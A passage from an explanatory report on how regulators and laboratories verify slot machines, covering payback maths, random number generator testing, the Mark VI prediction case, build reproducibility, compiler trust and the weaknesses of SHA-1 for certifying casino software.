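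The faulty code is not public, so it is hard to know what would have caught the error. Tracing the random numbers probably would not have caught it, because the original hands were genuine and the fault affected only what the machine paid for them. A reviewer could have treated the value of a credit as Ontario treats the RNG, by finding every place where the program uses or changes that value and checking what happens if a winning hand is still on the screen.

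Testing each feature separately would probably have missed the fault too, because it appeared only when players combined several features in a particular order, with an option turned on that most casinos left off. A better test would have used software to press buttons at random under every combination of options, so the testers would not have needed to imagine the trick in advance. After each press, the software would have checked that the machine had paid each hand only once, at the value the player had originally bet.

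If the software chose at random among ten actions at each step, a particular sequence of eight would come up about once in 100 million attempts. No human tester could make that many attempts, but computers running copies of the game could, especially if they used the memory locations from the submission to create winning hands. A similar check of payouts against hands played might have flagged Kane's first jackpot at the Fremont, since the machine paid him without dealing a new hand.

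## Testing the random number generator and the payback percentage

Random play can expose a fault like the Game King's, but it is a slow way to measure a game's payback percentage. Laboratories instead calculate the percentage from the symbols on the reels and the prizes in the pay table. The calculation assumes that the random number generator picks each stop as often as it should, so the laboratories test the generator too.

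### Calculating the payback

Consider a game with three reels, each with 20 equally likely stops: one jackpot symbol, four cherries, five bars and ten blanks. Only three matching symbols win. The reels can stop in 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 ways, and three cherries account for 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 of them. Multiplying each prize by its probability gives its contribution to the payback on a one-credit bet:

| Three of a kind | Ways out of 8,000 | Prize in credits | Contribution |
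|---|---|---|---|
| Jackpot symbols | 1 | 2,000 | 25% |
| Cherries | 64 | 50 | 40% |
| Bars | 125 | 16 | 25% |
| Total | 190 | | 90% |

For a reel game, GLI asks the manufacturer for the order of the symbols on each reel and a list of every winning combination, with its prize and the number of ways it can occur. The laboratory can then recalculate the payback percentage. Video poker is harder because the payback depends on which cards the player keeps, so GLI asks for any calculation of the payback under the best possible strategy.

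The Nevada Gaming Control Board requires a calculated payback of at least 75% on every wager a machine offers, so a manufacturer cannot offset a low payback on one-coin bets with a high payback on three-coin bets. On Harrigan's sample machine, for example, the top prize alone returns 2.3% of the money bet one coin at a time but 9.2% of the money bet three coins at a time, because tripling the bet multiplies that prize by twelve.

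Suppose someone replaces the jackpot symbol on one reel of the example game with a blank. The jackpot can no longer occur, and the payback falls to 65%, below Nevada's minimum. American Coin allegedly made a similar change to its poker machines. Anyone with a list of the symbols could find the change in minutes, but a player would probably not notice, because 189 of the 190 winning combinations still pay the same.

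Detecting the change through play alone takes a long time because individual results vary so much. The average squared prize in the original game is (1 × 2,000² + 64 × 50² + 125 × 16²) ÷ 8,000 = 524. Subtracting 0.81, the square of the average prize, and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of about 23 credits per play. After *n* plays, the standard error of the average (its typical distance from the true figure) is 23 ÷ √*n*. The difference between 90% and 65% is 0.25 credits per play, which equals two standard errors after roughly 33,000 plays. At ten plays a minute, that would take 55 hours.

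This figure is rough because it assumes the results follow a bell curve, when they depend heavily on about four jackpots. Counting jackpots would be somewhat quicker, because an honest machine would go 24,000 plays without one only about 5% of the time.

Casinos have much more data than any player. Nevada requires machines with several games to record the money wagered on each pay table and its calculated payback. A hundred altered copies of the example game in constant use would produce 33,000 plays in about half an hour. But somebody has to compare the actual payback with the calculated one, and Ontario's auditors found that the regulator there did not do this regularly.

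The Nevada Gaming Control Board requires machines that involve skill to make this comparison themselves. They must calculate their actual payback every 10,000 games and lock up after three consecutive results more than 4% away from the theoretical figure. The same rule would soon lock up a correctly working copy of the three-reel game, because its standard error after 10,000 plays is still 23 percentage points. The machine could not legally reduce these swings by paying less after a big win, since both Nevada and Ontario prohibit machines from changing how they work in response to how much they have kept.

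### Testing the generator's output

A biased generator can lower the payback even if the reels and prizes are as approved. If a tenth of the draws that should land on each jackpot stop landed on blanks instead, jackpots would be 27% rarer and the example game would return about 83%.

The usual check for bias is the chi-squared test, which compares how often each result came up with how often it should have. For each result, the tester subtracts the expected count from the observed count, squares the difference and divides by the expected count. The sum of these figures is the test statistic. Here is an invented example with 2,000 draws for one reel:

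| Symbol | Expected | Observed | (Observed − expected)² ÷ expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jackpot | 100 | 80 | 4.00 |
| Cherry | 400 | 410 | 0.25 |
| Bar | 500 | 520 | 0.80 |
| Blank | 1,000 | 990 | 0.10 |
| Total | 2,000 | 2,000 | 5.15 |

With four categories, a fair generator would produce a chi-squared statistic above 7.81 only 5% of the time. This generator's statistic is 5.15, so it passes at the 95% confidence level that Nevada uses. The jackpot symbol came up 20% too rarely, but in only 2,000 draws that could be chance. If the same proportions continued over 20,000 draws, the statistic would be ten times as large, 51.5, and the generator would fail.

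Laboratories therefore need a lot of data. For a game that draws five numbers from 1 to 49, GLI asks for a file of 51 million draws. It may also ask for about 96 million bits of raw output, taken before the numbers are scaled to the range the game needs. It warns manufacturers that collecting the data can take months.

The federal standard for bingo-type machines on tribal land, which FindLaw reproduces, uses a 99% confidence level. This makes the test easier to pass than Nevada's, which uses 95%, because the higher confidence level raises the limit. In the example, the limit would rise from 7.81 to 11.34.

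Oregon Administrative Rules' *Requirements for Randomness Testing* (2003) also uses 99%, but its definition of chi-squared leaves out the division by the expected count. The usual limits would be meaningless if testers followed that definition literally. But the same rule calls for "standard chi-squared analysis", so they presumably use the normal formula.

Counting how often each number comes up is not enough, because a generator that repeatedly produced the numbers 1 to 20 in order would have perfect counts. Laboratories therefore also test for patterns. A serial correlation test checks whether the result of one game is related to the result of the previous one. A gap test measures how many draws pass before a number comes up again. The coupon collector's test measures how many draws it takes to see every number at least once, which should average about 72 for a reel with 20 stops.

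Running more tests produces more false alarms. At the 95% level, a sound generator would fail at least one of 15 independent tests more than half the time. A laboratory has to decide in advance what to do about a failure, because repeating a test until the generator passes would make the result worthless. Nevada's standard does not specify a procedure, though the Board could set one when it approves a laboratory's methods.

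Some biases are too small to find by sampling. The tribal standard limits the bias from scaling to 1 in 50 million. Measuring a bias that small would take many trillions of draws, so a laboratory has to calculate it from the code.

Hardware generators, which take their numbers from a physical source such as electronic noise, need continued testing because their components can wear out or drift. Nevada requires a machine with a hardware generator to run a chi-squared test on its latest 10,000 outcomes and to stop play after two consecutive failures. At the 95% level, a sound generator would have about a 1 in 400 chance of failing two separate tests in a row, so the rule would occasionally stop a machine that is working properly.

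### Why a generator can pass and still be predictable

Nevada's regulation defines randomness as "observed unpredictability and absence of pattern" in events with definite probabilities. The word "observed" matters because a sequence can look random to anyone who does not know how the machine produces it.

Most software generators are pseudorandom. They store a number, called the state, and apply a fixed rule to get the next one. A toy version might multiply the state by 5, add 3 and keep the remainder after dividing by 16. Starting from 0, it produces 3, 2, 13, 4, 7, 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9 and 0, and then repeats. Each number comes up equally often, but anyone who knows the rule and sees a 13 can predict that a 4 comes next.

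A real generator has a much larger state, and players see only the symbols it selects, but those symbols can still reveal a lot about the state. A 32-bit state has about 4.3 billion possible values. If an observer could identify the exact stops on the three-reel game, each play would rule out all but about 1 in 8,000 of the values still possible. About 537,000 would remain after one play and 67 after two, and the third play would usually leave only the right one. A computer could test the values, but the observer would have to know the generator's rule and how far it advances between plays.

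Statistical tests look for general patterns without using any knowledge of the rule, so they do not attempt this kind of attack. Bassham, Rukhin and colleagues (2010) warn in *A Statistical Test Suite for Random and Pseudorandom Number Generators* that such testing cannot replace cryptanalysis, the attempt to break a generator by studying its design. The US standards agency NIST published their suite as SP 800-22. Saarinen (2022) says in *SP 800-22 and GM/T 0005-2012 Tests* that even the weakest pseudorandom generators pass the suite's tests easily.

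NIST (2022) accepted the criticism and decided to revise SP 800-22, in particular to reject its use for assessing cryptographic generators. Nevada's 2026 standard nevertheless lists SP 800-22 among the sets of tests a laboratory can use, along with Diehard and Dieharder. These tests are useful for catching programming mistakes, such as a scaling error that favours some cards, but they would be a poor safeguard against someone predicting the generator's output if Nevada relied on them alone.

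It will soon require more. Machines approved from 1 January 2027 that use a software generator must have a cryptographically secure one. The standard defines this as a pseudorandom generator that meets three conditions:

- It resists compromise by someone who knows its past or current internal state.
- It satisfies the next-bit test, which means that no practical method can use the earlier output to predict the next bit noticeably better than a coin toss.
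- It passes specified randomness tests.

A laboratory cannot run the next-bit test, because the test covers every practical method of prediction, including methods nobody has thought of yet. A reviewer can instead check that the manufacturer has correctly used a published algorithm that cryptographers have tried and failed to break, and that outsiders cannot guess its seed.

A generator that only applies a fixed rule cannot meet the condition about the internal state, because anyone who learns its current state can calculate all its later outputs. To recover from such a leak, it must mix in fresh unpredictable data. Nevada's standard does not state this explicitly, but AGCO requires software generators in Ontario to update their state periodically from an external source.

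For machines approved before 2027, Nevada's requirements are weaker. The generator must not start from the same seed every time, and it must keep producing numbers in the background at an average of at least 100 a second, so the result depends on exactly when the player presses the button. This makes prediction harder but does not prevent it. Someone who knew the sequence would still know the best moment to press, and at 100 numbers a second, a press within a twentieth of a second of that moment would land on one of only about ten numbers.

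### Predicting the Mark VI

In 2014, Ron Flores, who worked in surveillance at the Pechanga casino in Temecula, California, saw a man win repeatedly at a slot machine without tampering with it. Flores noticed that the man kept one hand in a satchel whenever he played. *Russian Gang Helps Casino Owners Discover Slot Machine Flaw* (Fountain, 2017) reports that Flores called the authorities, who arrested the man and found that he was a Russian national.

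A Missouri highway patrol corporal working for the state's gaming commission noticed that some machines were paying out more than they should and alerted the casinos, according to Richard Callahan, the US attorney in St. Louis, quoted in Riverfront Times' *How St. Louis Casinos Busted a Russian Crime Ring Targeting Slot Machines* (2017). Comparing actual with expected payouts thus exposed the scheme in Missouri, although such comparisons are informative only after many plays.

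A federal grand jury in St. Louis indicted four men on 10 December 2014 over a scheme against at least ten casinos in Missouri, Illinois and California. *Four Russian Nationals Indicted On Fraud Charges* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of Missouri) says they used electronic devices connected to a foreign server to predict the behaviour of one gaming machine model, the Aristocrat Mark VI. *Russian nationals accused of casino scheme* (Suhr, 2014) adds that the devices included smartphones and that the men flew in regularly from Moscow.

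The press release does not explain how the prediction worked. Leo Reyzin, a computer scientist at Boston University, told Fountain that the players seemed to be exploiting a weak pseudorandom generator by observing a pattern and working out the next result. Anyone who could do that would bet heavily only when a win was due. Commenting on a more detailed press account, Schneier (2017) wrote in *Hacking Slot Machines by Reverse-Engineering the Random Number Generators* that he had no idea how much of it was true, but he thought the weakness was easy to fix.

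Estimates of the winnings grew over time. In 2014 prosecutors sought to seize a little over $75,000, while Callahan said the total was certainly in six figures and possibly in seven. By 2017 he said that one trip could bring in around $100,000 and that the team had made 15 to 20 trips, which would total $1.5 million to $2 million. Three of the men pleaded guilty and were sentenced to two years in prison. The case against the fourth was dismissed for lack of evidence that he had physically taken part.

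Similar cases followed elsewhere. Police in Singapore arrested six people in 2016 for using phones to cheat at slot machines. In June 2017, the Las Vegas Sun reported, federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged members of an alleged crime syndicate with offences that included using a device to predict the behaviour of particular slot machine models. Card Player reported that the alleged targets were casinos in Atlantic City and Philadelphia.

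An inspector who compared the software on the Mark VI machines with the approved version would probably have found no mismatch because, according to the accounts, the attackers predicted the program's results rather than changing the program. Uniformity helps such attackers, since a method worked out on one machine should work on every other machine with the same build. Identical copies of an AI model have a similar weakness, because an attack developed on one will usually work on the others.

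Regulators already knew of this danger. In the 1990s, the Nevada engineer Ronald Harris predicted the results of keno, a lottery-style game. New Zealand Gazette's *Gaming Machine Technical Requirements*, from April 2002, listed unpredictability as a requirement separate from passing statistical tests. The tribal standard now requires that a generator's output be infeasible to predict, even for someone who knows its algorithm and all its past results. This is the right standard for the industry because manufacturers, laboratories and regulators all employ people who have read the code.

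Ontario required cryptographically strong generators in newly developed control programs submitted after 1 July 2020, but did not mention the attacks. Nevada's requirement takes effect more than 12 years after the St. Louis indictment and does not apply to machines approved earlier. The manufacturer of an older machine would have to get new software approved and install it in every casino that still has the machine, even if Schneier is right that the fix is easy to program.

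## Matching the reviewed source code to the approved build

Laboratories compile the source code themselves and compare the result with the manufacturer's files to make sure the manufacturer has not paired fair source code with a rigged build.

### Compiling the program again

GLI explains its method with an example of three files. RNG.dll is a library (a file of code that other programs load when they run), and it gets its seed from a hardware generator. Game.exe is the game, which calls RNG.dll whenever it needs a random number. Test.exe calls the same library to collect numbers for the statistical tests. In the simplest case, the check goes like this:

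1. The manufacturer sends the source code for all three files, together with its own compiled copies.
2. GLI compiles the source code independently.
3. GLI computes the hash of each file in both sets. If the hashes match, the manufacturer's files came from the source code it supplied.
4. GLI's report lists the hashes of Game.exe and RNG.dll.

The laboratory has to check each file separately, because replacing RNG.dll with a predictable version would not change the hash of Game.exe.

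A hash cannot cover the hardware that supplies the seed, so GLI separately confirms that the same kind of generator is used in testing and in the field. GLI's conclusions apply only to the RNG identified by these hashes. If the hashes change, the conclusions do not apply until GLI has examined the reasons.

The comparison is useful only if the laboratory compiles the same source code that its reviewers read. If the manufacturer sends a corrected version halfway through the review, the laboratory could read one version and compile another. GLI therefore requires final source code, and a laboratory could also record a hash of the source files when the review begins.

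GLI will sometimes watch the manufacturer compile the program instead, taking the hashes during compilation. The manufacturer has to discuss this with GLI before submitting the game. Watching is a weaker check because an observer can see which commands the programmer runs but not whether someone has tampered with the compiler or a library on the computer used for compilation.

### Why two honest builds can differ

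Two people can compile the same source code and get different files, most commonly because the compiler records the time. A Windows program usually has four bytes near its beginning that store the compile time, so a build made one second later differs in at least one byte. That difference changes about half the bits of a cryptographic hash. Someone comparing only the hashes cannot tell whether the files differ in a timestamp or in the pay table.

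Two builds of the same source code can differ for other innocent reasons. A compiler may copy the source folder's name into the build, and the laboratory's folder probably has a different name from the manufacturer's. A newer version of the compiler, or the same version with different settings, may translate the same line of code into different instructions. Some tools add a random identifier to every build, and some process the source files in whatever order the disk lists them.

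GLI requires the compiled code to be identical to the submitted copy, but it acknowledges that date and time stamps can cause differences and requires the manufacturer to provide a way to deal with them. One way is to compare the two files byte by byte and account for every difference. If only the four bytes of the timestamp differ, the match is nearly as good as an exact one.

The laboratory should decide for itself which bytes to ignore. A 4,000-credit prize can occupy just two bytes, so a comparison tool from the manufacturer that skipped slightly too much could hide a change to the top prize. Even a timestamp can matter, because a program can read the timestamp from its own file and use it, for example to help seed the RNG. A reviewer would have to notice this in the source code.

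Programmers can also remove the differences in advance, a practice called reproducible builds. They specify the exact compiler version and settings, replace the time of compilation with an agreed date, substitute standard names for the folders and process the files in a fixed order. Anyone who follows the same steps should then get a bit-for-bit identical file. The Debian and Tor software projects have worked on this since 2013 so that outsiders can check the programs they distribute.

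With a reproducible build, the laboratory can treat any difference as a failure, so it does not have to judge which differences are harmless. This means more work for the manufacturer, which must keep the build instructions and the old tools available for as long as anyone might want to repeat the build. For an AI model, the nearest equivalent would be to repeat the training, which takes far more computation than compiling a game.

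Under the Nevada Gaming Control Board's Regulation 14, the laboratory attests that the source code it reviewed produced software "materially identical" to the production software it tested. This standard allows some differences, but the phrase is not in the regulation's list of definitions. A laboratory should accept a different timestamp and reject a changed prize, but it has to decide for itself whether to accept, for example, a block of instructions that a newer compiler has rearranged. New Zealand's 2003 rules, published in the New Zealand Gazette, were stricter and required the compiled code to be identical both to the submitted copy and to the copies operating in venues.

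The looser wording matters because inspectors need the hashes of the files that the manufacturer will ship. If the laboratory's build differs slightly from the manufacturer's, the certificate must list the hashes of the manufacturer's build, with any differences the laboratory excused. With a reproducible build, the laboratory could take the hashes from files it had compiled itself.

### When the compiler is dishonest

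Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described in his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, how a compiler can add instructions to a build that do not appear in the source code.

Thompson's example was a compiler that recognised the Unix login program and added a secret password to it. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would see the trick, so he added a second one. When the compiler recognised that it was compiling a new version of itself, it inserted both tricks into the new version. After using this compiler once, he could delete both tricks from its source code. Compiling the clean source code would still produce a compromised compiler, because the existing compiler would insert the tricks again.

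A similar compiler could recognise a video poker game and add a hidden royal flush to the build without changing the source code. If the manufacturer and the laboratory both used that compiler, they would get the same rigged files and the hashes would match. This is a practical concern because the laboratory compiles the game with tools that GLI asks the manufacturer to supply. If the game does not compile on an ordinary PC, the manufacturer supplies the computer too.

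The simplest solution is for the laboratory to get its own copy of the compiler directly from the company that makes it. That company sells to many customers and has little reason to target one poker game. A fresh copy would also prevent less elaborate tampering. In 2015, altered copies of Xcode, Apple's programming tool, circulated in China and added hidden code to phone apps whose source code was clean.

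David A. Wheeler developed a way to test the compiler itself, called diverse double-compiling. Suppose the laboratory suspects compiler A and has its source code. It compiles that source code with an unrelated compiler, B, to produce a new compiler, C. C's instructions will differ from A's because B translated them, but C should translate other programs exactly as an untampered A would. The laboratory then uses C to compile A's source code again. If A has not been tampered with and its build is reproducible, the result should match A bit for bit. Any hidden code in A will be missing from the result, so the two files will differ.

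The test fails only if B contains a matching trick, which is unlikely if different people wrote B for different purposes. The larger difficulty is that the laboratory needs the compiler's source code, which makers of commercial compilers rarely provide. Without it, the laboratory can only examine the instructions in the build directly, which is slow for a whole game but feasible for a few critical routines, such as the one that turns random numbers into cards.

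A cheat at a manufacturer probably would not need Thompson's compiler, because hiding a trigger in the source code or altering a library that the build includes takes less skill. A laboratory that uses its own tools and requires the source code for every critical component has dealt with most of the realistic danger.

### What a Nevada certificate contains

When testing is complete, the laboratory gives the manufacturer a certificate to submit to the Board. Regulation 14.400 requires it to include:

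- a statement under penalty of perjury that the laboratory followed the Board's requirements and that, to the best of its knowledge and belief, the product meets Nevada's law, regulations and standards
- the laboratory's name, registration number and reference number, the places where it did the testing, and the start and end dates
- the attestation that the reviewed source code produced materially identical software
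- the product's part and version numbers
- the SHA-1 value of every applicable file as it would appear after installation, unless the Chair approves another method
- the configuration of the product during testing
- the names and versions of the approved test documents, any deviations from standard testing, and a full description of any tests outside the Board's approved checklists
- any issues the laboratory found and how they were resolved, and any modification the manufacturer did not identify
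- anything else the laboratory thinks the Board should consider

The words "after installation" are there because manufacturers often deliver software as a compressed package, which the machine unpacks into many files. An inspector could not check those files against a hash of the package.

The configuration matters because a fault may appear only with certain options turned on, as the Game King's did. If a certificate shows that the laboratory tested a machine with a feature turned off, the Board knows to ask about it.

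The attestation connects the source code to the build, and the hashes connect the build to the machines in casinos. But the required items do not include the compiler version or a hash of the source code, although the Chair can ask for more information. To repeat the compilation years later, an investigator would need the laboratory's stored records as well as the certificate. If those records were incomplete, the investigator would have to rely solely on the laboratory's statement that the build came from that source code.

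### Checksums and cryptographic hashes

The value of the certificate also depends on how hard it is to make a different file with the same hash. The National Indian Gaming Commission's *System Verification* (2017), a set of training slides from the federal regulator of tribal casinos, lists checksums, CRC-16, CRC-32, MD5, SHA-1, SHA-256 and SHA-512 as types of verification, though they offer very different levels of protection.

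A simple checksum has the same weakness as the toy hash that adds up a file's bytes. A cyclic redundancy check (CRC) treats the file as one long binary number, divides it by a fixed number using a special kind of arithmetic, and keeps the remainder. CRCs are good at catching accidental damage, which is what engineers designed them to do. A CRC-16 misses about 1 random change in 65,536, which would have met Nevada's old requirement to detect 99.99% of media failures in fixed chips.

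A CRC offers almost no protection against deliberate changes. In a file of a given length, flipping a particular bit always flips the same digits of the CRC, whatever the rest of the file contains. Suppose a four-digit CRC is 1100 for the approved program and 1010 for a rigged one, so the cheat needs to flip the two middle digits. If flipping one spare bit in the file flips the third and fourth digits, and flipping another flips the second and fourth, the cheat flips both bits. The fourth digit flips twice, so it doesn't change, and the CRC becomes 1100. A CRC-32 has 32 digits, but a computer can work out which bits to flip almost instantly.

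MD5, SHA-1 and SHA-256 are cryptographic hashes, in which the effect of flipping one input bit depends on all the other input bits. MD5 produces a 128-bit hash, SHA-1 a 160-bit hash and SHA-256 a 256-bit hash. There are two ways to attack them, and which one a cheat can use depends on the cheat's position.

### Matching a file that already exists

A casino owner who wants to cut the prizes, as American Coin allegedly did, starts with a program that a laboratory has already certified. The owner then has to produce an altered program with the same hash, which cryptographers call a second preimage.

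With a perfect 160-bit hash, finding a different file that matches the approved file's hash would take about 2¹⁶⁰ attempts. SHA-1 falls short of this because the attack gets easier as the approved file gets longer. *Second Preimages on n-bit Hash Functions for Much Less than 2ⁿ Work* (Kelsey and Schneier, 2005) showed that an attack on SHA-1 would take 2¹⁰⁶ steps, but only for a file of 2⁶⁰ bytes, about a billion gigabytes. By NIST's formula, an attack on a one-gigabyte game would take 2¹³⁶ steps.

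Nobody has published a cost for an attack of that size. As a rough estimate, 2¹³⁶ steps would cost more than 10²⁶ dollars at the 2020 rental prices that researchers used to price their attacks on SHA-1. That is over a trillion times the world's annual economic output. SHA-1 therefore still protects well against a casino or a thief who alters an approved program.

### Preparing two files together

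Somebody who controls the program before certification has a much easier task. That person can adjust both files, one fair and one rigged, until their hashes agree. This is a collision, and for SHA-1 it is affordable:

- The first practical collision, in 2017, cost $110,000 in rented computing, according to Tom's Hardware's *New 'Shambles' Attack Against SHA-1 Shows It’s Finally Time to Ditch It*.
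- By 2020 the price was about $11,000, as Leurent and Peyrin, in *SHA-1 is a Shambles*, calculated.
- Romailler (2025), in *How many RTX 5090 do you need to find a SHA-1 collision*, estimated that rented graphics cards could find one in under five days for less than $12,000. Two cards at home would take 296 days and cost about $5,500, including electricity.

These prices are for the simplest kind of collision, in which the two files start identically and differ only in a short stretch of apparently random data. A cheat could write a program that reads this data and pays fairly or unfairly depending on its value. But the unfair code would be in both versions, and a reviewer might find it.

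A chosen-prefix collision solves the cheat's problem because the two files can start with different programs. The cheat writes a fair game and a rigged one, then computes a few hundred bytes to add to each so that the hashes match. Leurent and Peyrin, who were the first to do this for SHA-1, put the cost at $45,000. They paid $75,000 for their own attack, which used 900 graphics cards for two months, because rental prices were higher at the time and they lost some time preparing it. By Romailler's figures, the work takes about three and a half times as long as a simple collision, which suggests a price of roughly $40,000 on the same rented cards.

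The cheat would submit the fair game with the extra bytes disguised as part of a picture or a table of numbers. The laboratory would read the fair game's source code, compile it and certify its SHA-1 value. The cheat would then ship the rigged game, which would pass an ordinary SHA-1 check in the casino. A reviewer could catch this only by asking what the extra bytes were for, and a few hundred strange bytes in a large graphics file would be easy to overlook.

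The table compares the methods. The dollar figures are Leurent and Peyrin's estimates from 2020.

| Method | Bits | Matching an approved file | Preparing a matching pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple checksum | Usually 8 to 32 | Trivial | Trivial |
| CRC-32 | 32 | Trivial | Trivial |
| MD5 | 128 | Not practical | Practical since 2009 |
| SHA-1 | 160 | Not practical | $11,000, or $45,000 for two different programs |
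| MD5 and SHA-1 together | 288 | Not practical | $720,000 |
| SHA-256 | 256 | Not practical | Not practical |

Recording both MD5 and SHA-1 values makes a collision harder to find, but the pair is still far weaker than SHA-256, even though it is 32 bits longer.

The weakness in SHA-1 therefore helps the manufacturer, or an employee who controls both what the manufacturer submits and what it ships. The price of a collision would not deter an insider who expected to win as much as Andre Nestor did from the Game King. But the insider could also hide a trigger in the source code for free, so a collision would appeal mainly to a cheat who expected the review to be thorough.

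### SHA-1 in Nevada's 2026 standard

The Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Proposed Amendments to Technical Standards for Gaming Devices and Associated Equipment* (2026) raises the minimum hash length from 128 bits, which allowed MD5, to 160 bits, which rules out MD5 but still allows SHA-1. Length is only a rough guide to a hash's strength. Finding a collision in a sound 160-bit hash should take about 2⁸⁰ steps, but Leurent and Peyrin's method finds one in SHA-1 in about 2⁶¹.

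A manufacturer may use SHA-256 for the check a machine runs at startup. For checks that an inspector requests, the Nevada Gaming Control Board requires SHA-1 and HMAC SHA-1, a version that mixes a key or seed into the calculation. The old standard asked for any suitable hash of at least 128 bits that accepted a seed, and mentioned HMAC SHA-1 in brackets, so the rewrite tied Nevada more closely to SHA-1 for these checks. The Board presumably wanted every machine to work with the same inspection tools and with its existing lists of approved hashes.

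The seeded version reduces the danger, because two files prepared to match would almost certainly give different results under a seed the cheat could not predict. But the certificate normally lists ordinary SHA-1 values, and anyone who checks only those would miss the substitution.

The new standard took effect on 13 March 2026, according to the Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Adoption of Technical Standard 1* (2026). NIST had been warning against this use of SHA-1 since 2006, when it told federal agencies to stop relying on SHA-1 wherever they needed protection against collisions, according to its policy on hash functions (NIST, 2022). In December 2022, NIST announced that it would retire SHA-1 completely by 31 December 2030, after which the federal government may not buy cryptographic modules that still use it. These rules do not bind state gambling regulators.

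Old machines are a reason to keep SHA-1 available, since many may be unable to compute anything else without new software. NIST accepts that people may need SHA-1 after 2030 to handle information they protected earlier. But old machines don't justify leaving SHA-256 off new certificates. A laboratory can compute it in seconds from the files it already has, and GLI's reports on random number generators may already use it. If an inspector later became suspicious, the Board could copy the files from the machine and compare their SHA-256 values with the certificate, even if the machine could only compute SHA-1.

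A laboratory could also attach a true digital signature to each approved file, to prove who had certified it. This would not fix a weak hash, because a signature normally covers the hash of a file instead of the file itself. Leurent and Peyrin demonstrated this by creating two identity certificates with the same SHA-1 value, one in the attacker's name and one in the victim's. A signature on the attacker's certificate was also valid for the victim's.

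Signatures also depend on public-key cryptography, some of which is now in doubt. In December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but they did not name the algorithms. The Hacker News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Confirm Internet Cryptography Weaknesses Found During AI Model Testing* (2026) reports that Mozilla, which makes Firefox, understands that at least one widely used public-key system is involved. The two companies said that NIST's post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics, do not share the weaknesses, so a regulator introducing signatures now would be better off using those standards.

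Nevada's standard already relies on public-key cryptography in one place. A server that supplies games to other machines must either check its programs bit by bit or encrypt their hashes with a key of at least 512 bits. If the manufacturer uses RSA, the best-known public-key system, that minimum is far too low, because researchers broke a 512-bit RSA key in 1999.

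## Checking the software in the casino

A laboratory's certificate lists the hashes of the approved files, which must then be compared with the hashes of the files on each machine. A machine can check its own files when it starts. An inspector can remove the machine's storage and hash its contents on other equipment, or connect a laptop and have the machine compute the hashes. A monitoring system can request the hashes over the casino's network. Removing the storage is the slowest method, but the only one that does not depend on software inside the machine.

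### The machine's own check

Nevada requires a machine to check its software automatically whenever it powers up, resets or detects an open door. Under the Nevada Gaming Control Board's current standard, the check goes like this:

1. Before loading any game software, the machine computes a hash of at least 160 bits for its control programs, data and graphics.
2. It compares the results with the values for the approved files, which it must store securely.
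3. It searches any rewritable storage for programs or data that should not be there, and tests the storage for damage.
4. If it finds a problem, it refuses to run the invalid program and locks until the operator intervenes.

Hashes alone would not reveal an extra file, because adding one leaves the approved files unchanged. Nobody can play during the check, and most of the delay comes from reading the files. A drive that reads 100 megabytes a second would take 10 seconds for a one-gigabyte game and almost 11 minutes for 64 gigabytes.

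If the checking program and its list of hashes were on the same rewritable drive as the game, someone who could change the game to reduce a prize could also edit the list to match. Nevada requires the machine to protect both the program and the list, but lets the manufacturer choose the method, subject to the Chair's approval.

A common method is a chain of trust, which starts from a chip that nobody can rewrite while it is in the machine. Suppose this boot chip contains the first program to run and the hash of the operating system, and the operating system contains the hash of the game. If a cheat alters the game to reduce the top prize from 4,000 credits to 400, the game's hash no longer matches, and the operating system does not run it. If the cheat then puts the new hash into the operating system, the operating system's own hash changes, and the program on the boot chip does not run the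 operating system. The cheat then has to open the machine and replace the chip.

With this design, every new game needs a new operating system file and a new boot chip. Manufacturers can avoid that by storing a public key on the chip and signing each release with the matching private key. The chip then accepts any release with a valid signature, including an old version with a known fault, or a rigged game if somebody misused the private key to sign it.

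Nothing in this design checks the boot chip, so its protection has to be physical. Nevada requires machines to resist forced entry and to have a cover over the circuit boards that hold the control programs. The cover must have a place for a lock, but the standard does not require a lock to be fitted.

The start-up check also covers only the files as they load. If somebody later altered the program in working memory, the machine would keep running the altered version until something triggered another check. In Ontario, AGCO requires machines to protect critical software while it runs, but does not specify how.

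Servers that supply games to many machines can run for months without restarting, so Nevada requires them to check their control programs at least every 24 hours and on request. The checking program must load from protected storage, block any invalid program, display a warning and keep its results for at least 90 days.

A cheat who knew when the daily check ran could install a rigged program just after it and restore the approved one before the next. Checking at unpredictable times would make this harder. The server must also be in a secure area and keep a log of who gained access and when, and that log might contain some evidence of the switch.

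### Removing the storage

An inspector who does not want to rely on the machine can read its storage on other equipment. Toms calls this the traditional method. The inspector takes the machine out of service, switches it off, opens the sealed compartment that holds the main circuit board and removes the chip, disc or drive. A Kobetron reader or a laptop with GLI's Verify+ program then computes the hash and compares it with the laboratory's value. The inspector then puts everything back, reseals the compartment and restarts the machine.

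Toms doesn't say how long this takes, but he describes the time out of service as significant. He adds that handling can damage the storage and that the machine may not restart properly. If each machine took 15 minutes, one inspector would need more than nine working weeks to check a casino with 1,500 machines.

The equipment for reading storage devices can also be a problem. The Queensland Office of Liquor and Gaming Regulation's *Program Storage Device Verification* (2023) notes that many readers for flash memory are custom-made, so carrying one for every type is expensive and inconvenient. Queensland makes manufacturers supply any reader the regulator lacks and normally requires them to put storage in sockets so that inspectors can remove it. The machine must also be able to list all its storage devices, including empty sockets. An inspector can compare that list with the circuit board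 and look for a chip that should not be there.

With this method, the inspector has to trust the reader and the list of approved hashes instead of the machine's software. Someone could tamper with either one, as Ronald Harris did when he altered the laptops that Nevada's inspectors used. GLI may have certified the game, written the checking program and compiled the list, so one mistake or one dishonest employee there could affect several steps. A regulator could use one laboratory's tool to check another's work, and training slides from the National Indian Gaming Commission also list a tool for verifying gaming software from another laboratory, BMM.

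Modern storage is harder to check reliably than the old EPROMs because a hard drive or flash card contains a small controller with its own software, which EPROMs lacked. The controller could in principle give the approved files to the device checking it and different ones to the machine, though this would take much more skill than swapping a chip.

Switching off the machine also erases its working memory, including any evidence of a program that existed only there. Missouri requires manufacturers to provide a way to copy that memory. An investigator who suspects tampering should make the copy before turning the machine off.

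### Having the machine compute the hashes

The Game Authentication Terminal (GAT) protocol lets an inspector get hashes without removing anything from the machine. When the Gaming Standards Association (2010), an industry body, set up a committee to standardise GAT, several versions were in use and the industry had no accepted way to check software at the machine. Nevada now requires machines to support version 3.5 or later.

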